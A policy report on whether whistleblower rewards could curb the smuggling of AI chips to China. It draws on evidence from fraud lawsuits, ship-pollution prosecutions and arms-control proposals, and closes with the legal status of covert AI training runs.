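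The False Claims Act has no such bonus, but employees still often complain internally. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, 897 of 1,666 employee whistleblowers (54 per cent) had done so before going to the authorities. They usually told a direct supervisor or top management, and very few used a company hotline.

The share who complained internally did not fall after the three court rulings. The estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3 points, so a large shift away from internal reporting is unlikely, at least for reward increases of this size.

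Interviews with whistleblowers produced similar findings. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had taken part in suits against drug companies, 22 of them employees of the company being sued. Nearly all the employees had first tried to fix the problem internally, and few had originally intended to sue.

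These figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and someone suing an employer has good reason to claim she warned it first. They also leave out employees whose complaints led the company to fix the problem, since those people rarely sue. The true share of employees who speak up internally is therefore probably higher than 54 per cent.

For the same reason, lawsuits make employers look worse than they are. The whistleblowers who had complained internally said their employers ignored 60 per cent of the allegations, tried to cover up 10 per cent and began investigating only 6 per cent.

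An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate. So some employees who bypass their employers are probably right to do so. At a small reseller whose owner arranged the smuggling, an employee may have no one but the owner to report to internally.

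### The British case against rewards

The most detailed official argument against rewards is *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), by two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. They agreed to study American programmes in 2013, after a parliamentary commission on banking standards had looked into whistleblowing. They visited several American agencies and sent a member of staff to work at the SEC.

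The regulators concluded that rewards were unlikely to increase the number or quality of reports. None of the American agencies they visited had seen a significant increase in either, and the regulators knew of no empirical evidence of one. The number of whistleblowing cases at the Financial Conduct Authority had risen 55 per cent in 2012 and 42 per cent in 2013 without rewards.

They also argued that rewards would help very few people. Less than 1 per cent of their own whistleblowing cases led to a fine, and the SEC had made only a handful of awards. The whistleblowers they heard from wanted better protection for everyone instead of large payments to a tiny minority.

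The regulators also worried that rewards might attract opportunists with rumours, tempt people to lure others into crimes, and make witnesses less credible in court. They thought a programme would be complicated and expensive to run. They disliked the idea of paying bankers millions for doing what was arguably already their duty, and feared that rewards would undermine the internal reporting systems they wanted banks to build.

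The evidence on numbers was weak even at the time of the visit, because the SEC had opened its programme only two years earlier and cases take several years to produce awards. The comparison of health care with other industries was already available, although it covered lawsuits rather than reports to a financial regulator. The later study of court rulings also contradicts the claim that rewards do not increase reporting, and it does not support the fear about internal systems.

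In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) respond to European sceptics in general, complaining that even important institutions have made claims about rewards that lack empirical support or contradict independent research. This criticism is fair of the 2014 note's predictions about the number of reports, but less fair of its point about how few people benefit.

The objection that few people benefit also holds for the chip bill, which would pay nothing for a useful tip that did not lead to a fine.

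British opinion has since shifted. *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards*, a paper from the defence and security think tank RUSI, questioned whether the note's findings were still relevant nearly a decade later. It pointed out that people who report financial crime can be shut out of lucrative careers for life.

British officials have become more willing to try rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In February 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, said publicly that Britain should pay whistleblowers. HMRC introduced its rewards for tax informants in November 2025, but it is too early for the scheme to have produced useful results.

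### Which findings apply to chip distributors' staff

The main studies measure different things, and only some of them isolate the effect of a reward.

| Evidence | What the researchers or agency counted | Does it isolate the effect of rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Frauds that employees exposed | Partly: health care may differ in other ways |
| Dey and colleagues | Lawsuits, and how many the government joined or defendants settled | Largely, for increases in existing rewards |
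| Call and colleagues | Penalties and prison sentences | No |
| SEC | Tips and awards | No |
| Laboratory experiments | Reports of staged misconduct for small sums | Yes, but in an artificial setting |

None of the evidence on rewards concerns export controls. The potential whistleblower most like the people in the False Claims Act studies is probably an employee of a large American server maker, such as a sales manager. Like them, she would be reporting a company that can pay a large fine, and she could sue in an American court if it fired her. About 16 per cent of the suits that Dey and colleagues studied involved the Department of Defense, which buys complicated equipment from similar companies, and another 56 per cent involved the health department.

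Evidence from junior staff, such as shipping clerks, may be nearly as useful as evidence from their bosses. Ordinary employees filed 59 per cent of the employee suits, and defendants settled 25 per cent of those, compared with 28 per cent of suits by middle managers and 33 per cent of suits by senior managers. The expected reward of $140,000 would also be worth nearly three years' pay to a typical American employee.

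The results are much harder to apply to a clerk at a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur. Dyck and colleagues studied only companies with large assets, and Dey and colleagues followed whistleblowers who were suing under American law. People abroad do send tips to American agencies, and China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most in 2025. But the SEC does not publish how many of those people were insiders or how many would have written without the prospect of a reward.

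## Do rewards reduce violations?

A reward programme could bring BIS many more reports without reducing the number of chips that reach China. To reduce smuggling, it would have to make potential smugglers fear that an insider will report them. Grunewald, who supports the chip bill, says the effect of rewards on violations is understudied.

Most existing studies find that companies behave better when whistleblowers become a greater threat. But these studies mainly cover listed companies and hospitals. Research on small ambulance firms, which have more in common with a smuggler's front company, found a much weaker effect.

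### Why counting cases does not work

Researchers can't count the violations that stay hidden, only those that are reported or otherwise detected. The number of detected cases depends on how many violations there are and what share of them is detected. A successful reward programme should reduce violations and increase the share detected, so the number of detected cases could rise or fall.

A reward programme can reduce smuggling whether the number of detected shipments rises or falls. Suppose smugglers send 100 illegal shipments a year and BIS detects 25 of them, and a reward programme then doubles the detection rate to 50 per cent. If smugglers cut back to 60 shipments, BIS detects 30 and smuggling appears to have grown, but if they cut back to 40, BIS detects 20 and smuggling appears to have shrunk.

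Researchers therefore look for signs of violations in records that cover everyone, such as odd patterns in company accounts or a surge in one type of medical bill. They then compare companies that face a greater threat from whistleblowers with those that face less of one.

### Accounting fraud, insider trading and tax

The SEC's reward programme began for all listed American companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group for comparison. Berger and Lee (2022) used state laws to get round this. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had broad versions of the False Claims Act. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, an insider could argue that the company had defrauded the state, and sue for a reward. Companies in which those funds invested had therefore been exposed to whistleblower rewards before the SEC's programme began in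 2011, while other companies had not.

Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely managers are to have manipulated them. After 2011, the risk fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that state laws already covered.

The SEC's programme also protected whistleblowers from retaliation, so rewards may not explain the whole fall. However, Berger and Lee found that the state laws also reduced the risk, by 11.5 per cent, and that the effect was larger where whistleblowers had more money to gain. Lee's earlier doctoral dissertation estimated the effect at 7 per cent, so the estimate depends partly on the method.

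The main weakness is that the F-score detects suspicious accounts, which are not the same as fraud. Managers who feared whistleblowers might have hidden fraud better instead of stopping it. Pension funds also don't choose companies at random, so the two groups might have changed differently after the financial crisis anyway.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared 317 large listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that had no known complaint. Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference* reports that the companies with complaints went on to have fewer accounting irregularities and to avoid tax less aggressively. The improvement lasted at least two years.

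But Gheorghiu notes in *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* that the accused companies had been more likely than others to misreport before anyone complained. Companies with unusually bad accounts may improve anyway, because a bad spell ends or a new finance director arrives. Nearly all the complaints also came before the SEC offered its current rewards, so Wilde's results show the effect of an accusation, whether or not it was rewarded.

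Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, tested whether the SEC's programme made executives less willing to trade on inside information. He looked for companies where the programme was likely to matter most, such as those that had lobbied against it. He also tried picking out companies with weak internal reporting systems, and companies whose share price rose when the law passed.

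Raleigh's data covered 19,999 share purchases by top executives from 2007 to 2014, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (2020). At companies that had lobbied against the programme, executives' profits on these purchases fell by 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points a day relative to those at other companies. If that gap lasted a month of trading, an executive who bought $100,000 of shares would make roughly $1,000 to $2,000 less.

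The three ways of choosing companies gave similar results, which is reassuring. But lower profits do not prove there was less illegal trading, since executives can buy their own company's shares legally. The period also includes the 2008 crash and recovery, when some companies' shares rebounded much more than others.

Amir, Lazar and Levi (2018) found that tax collections in Israel rose after the tax authority ran a publicity campaign encouraging people to inform on tax evaders. The campaign covered the whole country, so the researchers had to separate its effect from anything else that changed tax payments at the time. The study also tests publicity more than the size of a reward.

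### Medicare spending after whistleblower suits

Medicare keeps a record of the bills it pays, so researchers can see whether a suspicious type of spending falls after a lawsuit. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, grouped False Claims Act suits with similar allegations and analysed the four largest groups for which he had data.

For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three groups, he based the estimate on other types of care whose costs had risen in a similar way, sometimes in different years. For the fourth, which concerned unnecessary hospital admissions, he based it on hospitals in states where whistleblowers had not sued anyone over admissions. He then added up the difference between estimated and actual spending over five years.

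| Allegation | Settlements | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to claim extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that did not require a stay | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
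| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

On these figures, savings were about 10 times settlements. But the first group accounts for more than nine-tenths of the savings. Excluding that group, the suits saved about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of roughly $1 billion.

The first group also has the most doubtful estimate. Medicare was making about $500 million of these extra payments a month when a whistleblower sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, in November 2002. The payments then fell by more than half. However, hospitals had exploited the payment formula in use before 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may explain part of the fall.

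The total also depends on how fast spending would have grown without the suits. Assuming no growth, Leder-Luis estimates savings of $5.6 billion. Another estimate, which adjusts for events that affected all types of care at once, is $27.6 billion.

Botox is an exception because regulators approved it for migraine about two months after the settlement, so doctors could lawfully prescribe more of it. Similarly, a fine for selling H200s to China in 2025 would have less effect on later sales if BIS now licenses many of them.

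More recent research supports the estimate for unnecessary admissions. Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, found that anti-fraud suits reduced hospitals' admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without increasing deaths. They estimated the savings at $1.3 billion over five years.

### Ambulance firms that could close down

*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025), which Leder-Luis also worked on, had a much less encouraging result. It examined non-emergency ambulance rides that took kidney patients to and from dialysis. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on these rides between 2003 and 2017, although many of the patients could have travelled safely by car.

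The researchers compared court districts before and after their first case against an ambulance firm, using districts without a case as the comparison group. In the two years after a first criminal case, Medicare's payments for these rides fell by 19 per cent. There was no measurable change after a first civil suit, but that estimate is imprecise and compatible with a fall of up to about 23 per cent. The Justice Department can also bring civil suits without a whistleblower, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of rewards.

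Medicare had far more success when it began, in some states, to require proof that a patient needed an ambulance before it would pay for regular rides. Payments fell by 68 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that patients' health suffered.

Eliason and colleagues blame the weak effect of lawsuits partly on firms that could spend the money and shut down before the government recovered it. In 27 cases for which they obtained records, the government had recovered 51 per cent of what the defendants owed. In 11 of those cases, it had recovered less than a fifth.

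Firms also had little reason to expect a lawsuit. The researchers estimate that between 2007 and 2014, a fraudulent firm had a 3.8 per cent chance of facing a civil case and a 2.4 per cent chance of facing a criminal one. A firm could expect to lose about $72,000 to penalties, while the firms that ended up in court had each received about $5.4 million from Medicare.

Medicare's payments to firms facing criminal charges fell almost to zero, whereas firms facing civil suits carried on much as before. An owner can go to prison on criminal charges even if the company has no money to pay a civil penalty.

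The number of rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, even though whistleblowers could earn rewards under the False Claims Act throughout that period. The rewards did not stop the fraud, though it might have been worse without them.

### What the benefits cost

Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblowers' health-care suits in 2018. This includes up to $99.1 million at the Justice Department, $7.1 million at the health department's inspector general and $2.3 million in the courts.

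His figures allow a rough estimate of the programme's return. Health-care suits that whistleblowers filed up to 2012 brought in $26.5 billion, of which the whistleblowers received $4.2 billion and the government kept about $22.2 billion. If handling the suits had cost $108.5 million in each of the 26 years from 1987 to 2012, the total would be $2.8 billion, and the government would have received about $8 for every dollar it spent. Adding the $18.9 billion of estimated savings raises the return to nearly $15. Leaving out the doubtful first group of savings lowers it to a little over $8.

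This calculation is not adjusted for inflation. It probably overstates the government's costs, because the Justice Department figure includes work unrelated to whistleblowers, but it leaves out what companies spend. Leder-Luis suggests that lawyers for both sides might cost about $109 million a year, or $244,000 per suit. The per-suit figure seems low for cases like the one Tenet settled for $788 million.

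Nobody has a good figure for compliance costs. Leder-Luis does not measure them, and Berger and Lee do not assess the costs of whistleblower laws. Lee and Qin found that auditors charged significantly more at companies facing whistleblowing allegations, whether or not the allegations had substance. An honest server distributor could face similar costs. It might hire more staff to check its customers or turn away a legitimate buyer in Malaysia to be safe.

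The return is also overstated if some of the information would have arrived without a reward. When court rulings made False Claims Act suits more profitable, the number of suits rose by 6.9 per cent, so about 100 of every 107 people who sued on the better terms would have sued on the old ones. An agency with a small budget could have spent the extra money paid to those 100 on investigators.

Leder-Luis adds that rewards are expensive if the government could find the same fraud itself, perhaps by searching Medicare's records with software. BIS has no comparable record of where every server is. If Congress requires exporters to track advanced chips, BIS may learn about some diversion without an insider's tip, and paying for the same information would be worse value.

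Medicare's return is also measured in dollars, whereas deterring a chip smuggler saves the government almost no money. The benefit is that fewer chips reach China, and officials would have to decide how much that is worth.

### Would chip smugglers be deterred?

A listed company's market value can fall by far more than the fine. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) found in *Whistle-Blowing* that when a whistleblower's allegations became public, the company's share price fell by an average of 2.8 per cent relative to the market over five days. For a server maker worth $20 billion, that would be a loss of $560 million, about 11 times the $50 million fine in the sales manager's case.

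A front company has no share price to protect, and its owner can dissolve it and register another. Like the reseller with $2 million in the earlier example, the company may gain more from smuggling than BIS could collect from it.

Suppose rewards raise the chance of being caught from 10 to 30 per cent. For a listed company facing a $50 million fine, the expected fine rises from $5 million to $15 million, so smuggling for a $10 million profit no longer pays. A front company with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss rises from $200,000 to just $600,000 and smuggling remains profitable for its owner.

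The estimates for listed companies are therefore probably too high for chip diversion. This is an inference, because nobody has measured how rewards affect chip smuggling, and the ambulance study is only a rough parallel.

Suppose half of all smuggled chips pass through companies with a lot to lose, and that rewards reduce smuggling through those companies by 17 per cent, the middle of Berger and Lee's range, but have no effect on the other half. Total smuggling would then fall by 8.5 per cent. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so a reduction of that size would have meant about 56,000 fewer.

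Even that could be too optimistic, because Chinese buyers might turn to other smugglers. A similar shift happened in the Medicare suits over spine procedures. Spending on hospital stays fell by $539 million, but spending on procedures without a stay rose by $258 million, which cancelled nearly half the saving.

On the other hand, front companies need suppliers, and a large manufacturer may refuse to supply them if it fears that its own sales staff will report a suspicious order. Rewards could then reduce smuggling even if the front company's owner doesn't fear a fine. This would work less well for servers that have already passed through several resellers.

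The ambulance study also suggests that checks before a sale may do more than penalties afterwards. For chips, the nearest equivalent is the review of export licence applications, where BIS requires a licence. An employee who knows that the buyer on an application is a front could help BIS refuse the licence before any servers leave. But under either version of the chip bill, she would earn nothing unless someone also paid a fine.

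## What have rewards achieved in shipping, smuggling and weapons control?

Crooked ambulance firms could spend their takings and close before the government recovered the money, and a chip smuggler's front company could do the same. It is harder for a shipowner to avoid paying, because a ship has to enter an American port to load cargo in the United States, and officials can hold it there until the owner puts up money.

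Ship pollution has a lot in common with chip diversion. Most of the witnesses are foreign, the offence usually takes place out of sight of American officials, and informants may be living among the people they accuse. The United States has paid such informants for decades, so ship pollution cases are probably the best available test of whether rewards work across borders. It has also offered rewards for information about nuclear weapons and smuggled military technology, but those offers have produced much less.

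### How a sailor's report becomes an American case

Oil and water collect in the bilge, the lowest part of a ship. Under MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, the crew must run this mixture through a separator before pumping it overboard, and enter each discharge in an Oil Record Book. Some engineers pump it straight into the sea and falsify the book.

Congress passed the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships in 1980 to enforce the MARPOL treaty. A foreign ship may have dumped its oil mid-ocean, outside American jurisdiction, so prosecutors often charge companies with falsifying their records (Raanan, 2022, *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases*). Bringing a false Oil Record Book into an American port is an offence wherever the dumping happened.

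A typical case goes through these stages:

1. A crew member gathers evidence and contacts the Coast Guard. The Society of Environmental Journalists carries the story of Salvador Lopez, who nervously handed an inspector in Baltimore a note saying that he had a secret. He had hundreds of photographs on his phone as proof of illegal dumping.
2. Inspectors board the ship, compare its pipes and logs with the evidence, and question the rest of the crew.
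3. If the Coast Guard has reasonable cause to suspect a violation, it can ask customs officials not to let the ship leave. The owner can free the ship by posting a bond and agreeing to leave the captain and usually eight to ten other crew members behind as witnesses, according to National Law Review's *MARPOL SOS* (2024).
4. Prosecutors bring charges, and the company pleads guilty or stands trial.
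5. After a conviction, the judge can award up to half of the fine to the people whose information led to it.

The bond makes it much easier to collect the fine. The German operator of the *MV Donald*, a cargo ship that reached San Diego in May 2022, posted a $1.1 million bond to get the ship released. It later agreed to pay $1.25 million, according to The Columbian's *After 379 days stuck in San Diego, sailors who witnessed environmental crime* (2023).

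Sailors can also bring evidence that inspectors can check on the spot. Emmanuel Nestal, a crew member on the *Diamond Queen*, gave the Coast Guard photographs and videos of an altered pumping system. He pointed out a valve where inspectors do not normally look and handed over a falsified log of the ship's tank levels. Other sailors then confirmed his account, according to *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2020). The chief engineer had altered the log to match the Oil Record Book, so an inspector who only compared the two might have found nothing wrong.

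### Most prosecutions start with the crew

Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) covers 100 successful prosecutions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) between 1993 and 2017. Whistleblowers' reports led to 76 of them. The government obtained more than $270 million in sanctions, and courts awarded more than $33 million to 206 people, or about $160,000 each. A law firm that represents whistleblowers compiled these figures. The Justice Department estimated that whistleblowers' reports led to more than half of prosecutions over oily water, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012).

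An award of $160,000 would be eight years' pay for a sailor who earns $20,000 a year, but less than one year's pay for the sales manager in the earlier example. Some awards are far larger. In 2007, a dozen crew members received $437,500 each for exposing Overseas Shipholding Group, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One of them had kept a journal hidden inside another book. The company was sending a second crew member home to the Philippines when he reached the Coast Guard with a hotel night clerk's help.

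The National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?* puts the average reward at 28.8 per cent of the money the government collected, but the totals above imply about 12 per cent. Both figures could be right if whistleblowers received a smaller share of the largest fines. For example, if one whistleblower received half of a $1 million fine and another received 5 per cent of a $9 million fine, the average share would be 27.5 per cent, but together they would have received only 9.5 per cent of the money.

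American prosecutors clearly depend on crews, but it is harder to tell how much the crews' reports depend on rewards. The reward was available throughout the period, so there are no earlier cases for comparison. Kohn (2019), in *Maritime Whistleblowers*, quotes a court filing in which the Justice Department said that very few other countries had any record of prosecuting deliberate MARPOL violations, but those countries may simply have tried less hard.

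Shipping companies' complaints are more informative. Maritime Professional describes sailors who collect photographs and memoranda for months and hand them over only when they reach an American port. They may choose American ports partly because officials there are more likely to act, but the chance to receive half the fine is an obvious reason to wait. None of this evidence shows whether ships now dump less oil.

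### What the reports cost crews and companies

The six witnesses from the *MV Donald* spent more than a year in San Diego, although nobody had accused them of a crime. The government took their passports. One sailor had a child he had never met, and the captain's family had fled the war in Ukraine without him. In November 2022 the crew asked a judge to let them give evidence and go home. Prosecutors filed their first charges two days later but opposed the request.

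Five of the six testified for the government and could share half of a $937,500 fine, or about $94,000 each. The captain testified for the defence.

Long stays are common. A National Law Review article calculates that from 2010 to 2023 an average of 265 days passed between the Coast Guard's inspection and a plea agreement or indictment. Some sailors stayed for well over 500 days. The Coast Guard limited stays to 120 days from about 2001, but dropped the limit around 2010 because it suspected some defence lawyers of using delay as a tactic. The article proposes a new limit of 180 days.

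Owners must pay the witnesses' wages, food and lodging. Winston & Strawn's *Two Significant Developments in US MARPOL Compliance Enforcement* warns that these costs can push a company into accepting a plea deal it would otherwise reject. If an owner stops paying, the crew can lose their lodging. The Los Angeles Times' *Ship's Woes Leave 13 Sailors Stranded* describes witnesses from the cargo ship *Katerina* who had to leave their hotel and sleep on the floor of a charity's offices.

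A sailor who knows this may keep quiet to spare his colleagues months away from home. In the earlier formula, this concern would reduce M, the value he places on seeing the violation reported.

#### Waiting for an American port

Maritime Professional reports one operator's complaint about a whistleblower whose ship had called at 16 ports in eight months. Company superintendents had visited four times, but he had not told any of them about the dumping. He had the same incentive to wait that economists see in percentage rewards generally, and dumping can continue while a whistleblower waits.

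But telling the company doesn't always end the problem. In 2022 a junior crew member on the tanker *Swift Winchester* reported that a hose was carrying waste oil into the sewage tank and from there into the sea. The company, V.Ships Norway, investigated and dismissed the chief engineer. His replacement ordered the crew to clean an oily filter. They hosed it down on deck, and the waste ran overboard. A crew member then gave the Coast Guard photographs and video. The company was fined $2 million three years later, according to the US Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*.

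#### Suspected fabrication

George Chalos, a maritime lawyer whom Raanan interviewed, asked how many reports come from greed or vindictiveness. TradeWinds reports that court filings in the *MV Donald* case described the accused engineer's former subordinates as having a "deep hatred" of him. But neither Raanan nor Maritime Professional gives an example of a fabricated case.

Stephen Kohn, a partner in the law firm that compiled the figures on prosecutions, told Whistleblower Network News that there was no reported case of a whistleblower being punished for inaccurate information. This is only weak evidence that false reports are rare, since officials may drop a false report without punishing anyone. Checking a ship for altered pipes and falsified logs is better protection against lies, although an engineer with a grudge could perhaps tamper with a pipe himself.

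#### Unpredictable awards

The law sets a maximum award but no criteria for deciding the amount. Prosecutors asked the judge to give Nestal the maximum, which was half of a $1.5 million fine, or $750,000. The judge awarded him $375,000 after considering that he had taken part in the dumping and that other sailors had also cooperated.

A sailor on the *Nederland Reefer* received much less. He was eligible for up to $450,000, but in *United States of America v. Chartworld Shipping Corp. et al* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Delaware awarded him $25,000 because he had been slow to cooperate. His first accounts to investigators were sometimes inaccurate. The companies were fined $1.8 million, but only half of that was for violating the pollution law, so the choice of charges had already halved his maximum award.

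How soon sailors are paid varies too. The *Nederland Reefer* award came about a year after the Coast Guard boarded the ship, but a sailor on the *Gannet Bulker* sent his report over social media in March 2021, and the ship's manager did not plead guilty until July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters* describes how senior officers retaliated against the sailor by writing false, backdated evaluations to discredit him.

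### A standing offer for illegal nuclear weapons

Since 1955, the US *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act* has offered rewards for original information about illegal nuclear weapons and illegal "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The maximum reward is $500,000, which was worth about $6 million in today's money when Congress passed the law.

Under the US Code's *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards*, a person can qualify for a reward by leading the government to an atomic weapon or special nuclear material that someone has illegally made, acquired or brought into the United States. Information about an attempt or conspiracy can also qualify. The heading of the section that sets out the rewards also mentions illegal exports. Congress extended the law in 1974.

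The attorney general decides who gets a reward and how much, after consulting the Atomic Energy Commission. The president must approve any reward of $50,000 or more.

There seems to be no public record of a payment. This is weak evidence about whether the offer works, because there may have been almost nothing to report. The design is still useful for chips because an informant can earn a reward for leading officials to the illegal object even if nobody pays a fine. Under a similar law, the government could pay informants for each smuggled server that agents recover. Requiring the president's approval would make less sense for these rewards than for rewards involving atomic bombs.

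### Rewards for information on known smugglers

The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme pays for information about terrorism and some other threats. In March 2025 it offered up to $15 million for information that would disrupt the finances of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military branch that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. Iran Watch's *Rewards for Justice* (2025) shows that the offer concerned Chinese nationals accused of supplying the Guards with technology.

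Prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting American electronics. The prosecutors obtained arrest warrants in January 2024, but all four people were still fugitives when the State Department announced the reward, according to Pishtaz News (2025). CBS News reports that their known locations included Tehran, Beijing and Hong Kong.

VOA describes another reward offer, for information on Hossein Hatefi Ardakani, whom prosecutors accuse of buying American microelectronics for the Guards. His network is even more like those that smuggle chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security identifies front companies in it that were registered in Kuala Lumpur and shared addresses in Hong Kong.

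These offers concern people the authorities have already identified. They may help find a fugitive or expose more of his network, but they are not mainly designed to reveal unsuspected smuggling schemes. They can also come very late. Iran Watch's *FBI Announces Reward for Information Leading to Arrest of Iranian* (2018) reports a $3 million offer for Hossein Larijani, whom prosecutors had charged eight years earlier over 6,000 radio modules that went to Iran through Singapore.

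Informants in Tehran or Beijing could face far worse than losing their jobs. Rewards for Justice accepts tips through encrypted messaging apps and promises confidentiality. That confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a particular offer has worked.

The reward offers concerning Iranian procurement are not a good model for most chip smuggling to China, because an ordinary Chinese internet company is not a terrorist organisation. The State Department's separate programme on transnational organised crime, which offered the Larijani reward, might be a better model. Like Rewards for Justice, it can offer a large sum without waiting for a fine.

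### Citizens as treaty inspectors

Some arms-control thinkers wanted citizens to report their own governments. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, discussed the idea in 1946. Seymour Melman, an American engineer, developed it in a 1958 book on inspection. According to Bansak (2012), he reasoned that a major breach of a disarmament treaty would need many people, and that a single leak could ruin the plan.

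Szilard's later version, proposed in 1961, would have paid informants $1 million tax-free, according to *Societal Verification* by the physicist Rotblat (1993). The accused government would provide the money and get it back if the information proved false. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed that the United Nations offer rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

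Supporters had some reason for optimism. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1960 that he was ready to sign such a proposal. In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of respondents in each country said they would report secret weapons work, and scientists and engineers were especially willing. But the question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, so Portnoy doubted that all of them had their own government in mind.

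Portnoy also saw practical problems. A hostile government could stop a reward from reaching an informant or keep her from leaving the country. False reports could overwhelm inspectors, and a government planning to cheat might send some of them itself. (Iraqi defectors' false claims about weapons programmes later showed how damaging bad testimony could be.) He suggested copying the European Commission on Human Rights, which had dismissed about 95 per cent of applications without asking the accused government to comment.

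The number of possible informants would depend on what the treaty banned. Portnoy thought thousands of people would know about a missile build-up large enough to change the balance of power. But if a treaty banned all nuclear weapons, a small group might be able to hide three or four warheads. Smuggling tens of thousands of chips is more like the missile build-up, although each freight worker may see only a few crates.

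Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War but had doubts about paying people, because he thought reporting should mainly be a moral duty and rewards might encourage false reports. He also suggested ignoring anonymous reports, which would exclude many of the people with the most to fear.

Treaties never adopted the idea of relying on citizens to report violations. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton workshop, attributes this to American fears of spying during the Cold War and to the development of surveillance planes and satellites, which let governments watch large weapons sites without relying on the other side's citizens. A proposal for a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizen reporting also failed during negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

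Nobody therefore knows whether such rewards would have worked. Satellites are less able to replace informants in chip cases, because they can photograph a data centre but cannot read the serial numbers of the chips inside. Some proposed AI agreements include whistleblower clauses for similar reasons.

### Which chip cases resemble ship cases?

Ship-pollution rewards have three advantages: the authorities can hold the ship, the sailor can bring evidence that inspectors can quickly check, and the award sometimes arrives within about a year. Chip cases share these advantages to varying degrees.

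| Chip case | What could American authorities hold? | What evidence could an insider bring? | Could the insider be paid quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers waiting at an American airport | The servers | Shipping papers and the crate's location | Yes, if a new law paid for seizures |
| An American server maker | Its money and future exports | Orders, emails and serial numbers | Perhaps, if the company settled early |
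| A small reseller in Malaysia | Probably very little | Delivery records and photographs of servers | Unlikely under a percentage scheme |
| A foreign data centre renting chips to a banned customer | Future chip deliveries, and perhaps a supplier's money | Contracts and computer logs | Only if a supplier paid a fine or the law offered a flat bounty |

The airport case is the closest match to chip smuggling. Agents could check the crate that afternoon, but the chip bill's award formula doesn't count seized goods. If Congress changed that, a $20 million shipment could ensure there was money for an award, much as a shipowner's bond does, provided the government won the right to keep or sell the servers.

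Servers don't need to return to the United States once they leave. A clerk at a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur could photograph their serial numbers as easily as a sailor photographs a pipe, but American inspectors would need Malaysian help to enter the building. By the time the inspectors got that help, the servers could be in China.

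## Could rewards expose a covert training run?

A clerk who photographs the serial number of a smuggled server has strong evidence of a crime, but an engineer who learns of a secret training run may have no violation to report for a reward. The training may be legal, because no country appears to cap the size of the AI models that companies may train.

### Which rules could a secret run break?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A developer could break these laws by hiding an incident involving an unreleased model, but neither law limits the size of a training run.

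The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a declaration. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. However, the duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a developer that kept its model entirely to itself could argue that it had nothing to report.

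If the run also broke American export law, an insider could seek a reward under the proposed chip whistleblower programme, but only for reporting the export violation.

Two bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A run that large would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. Covered companies would have to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and accept outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A company that trained such a model in secret would probably break several of these rules.

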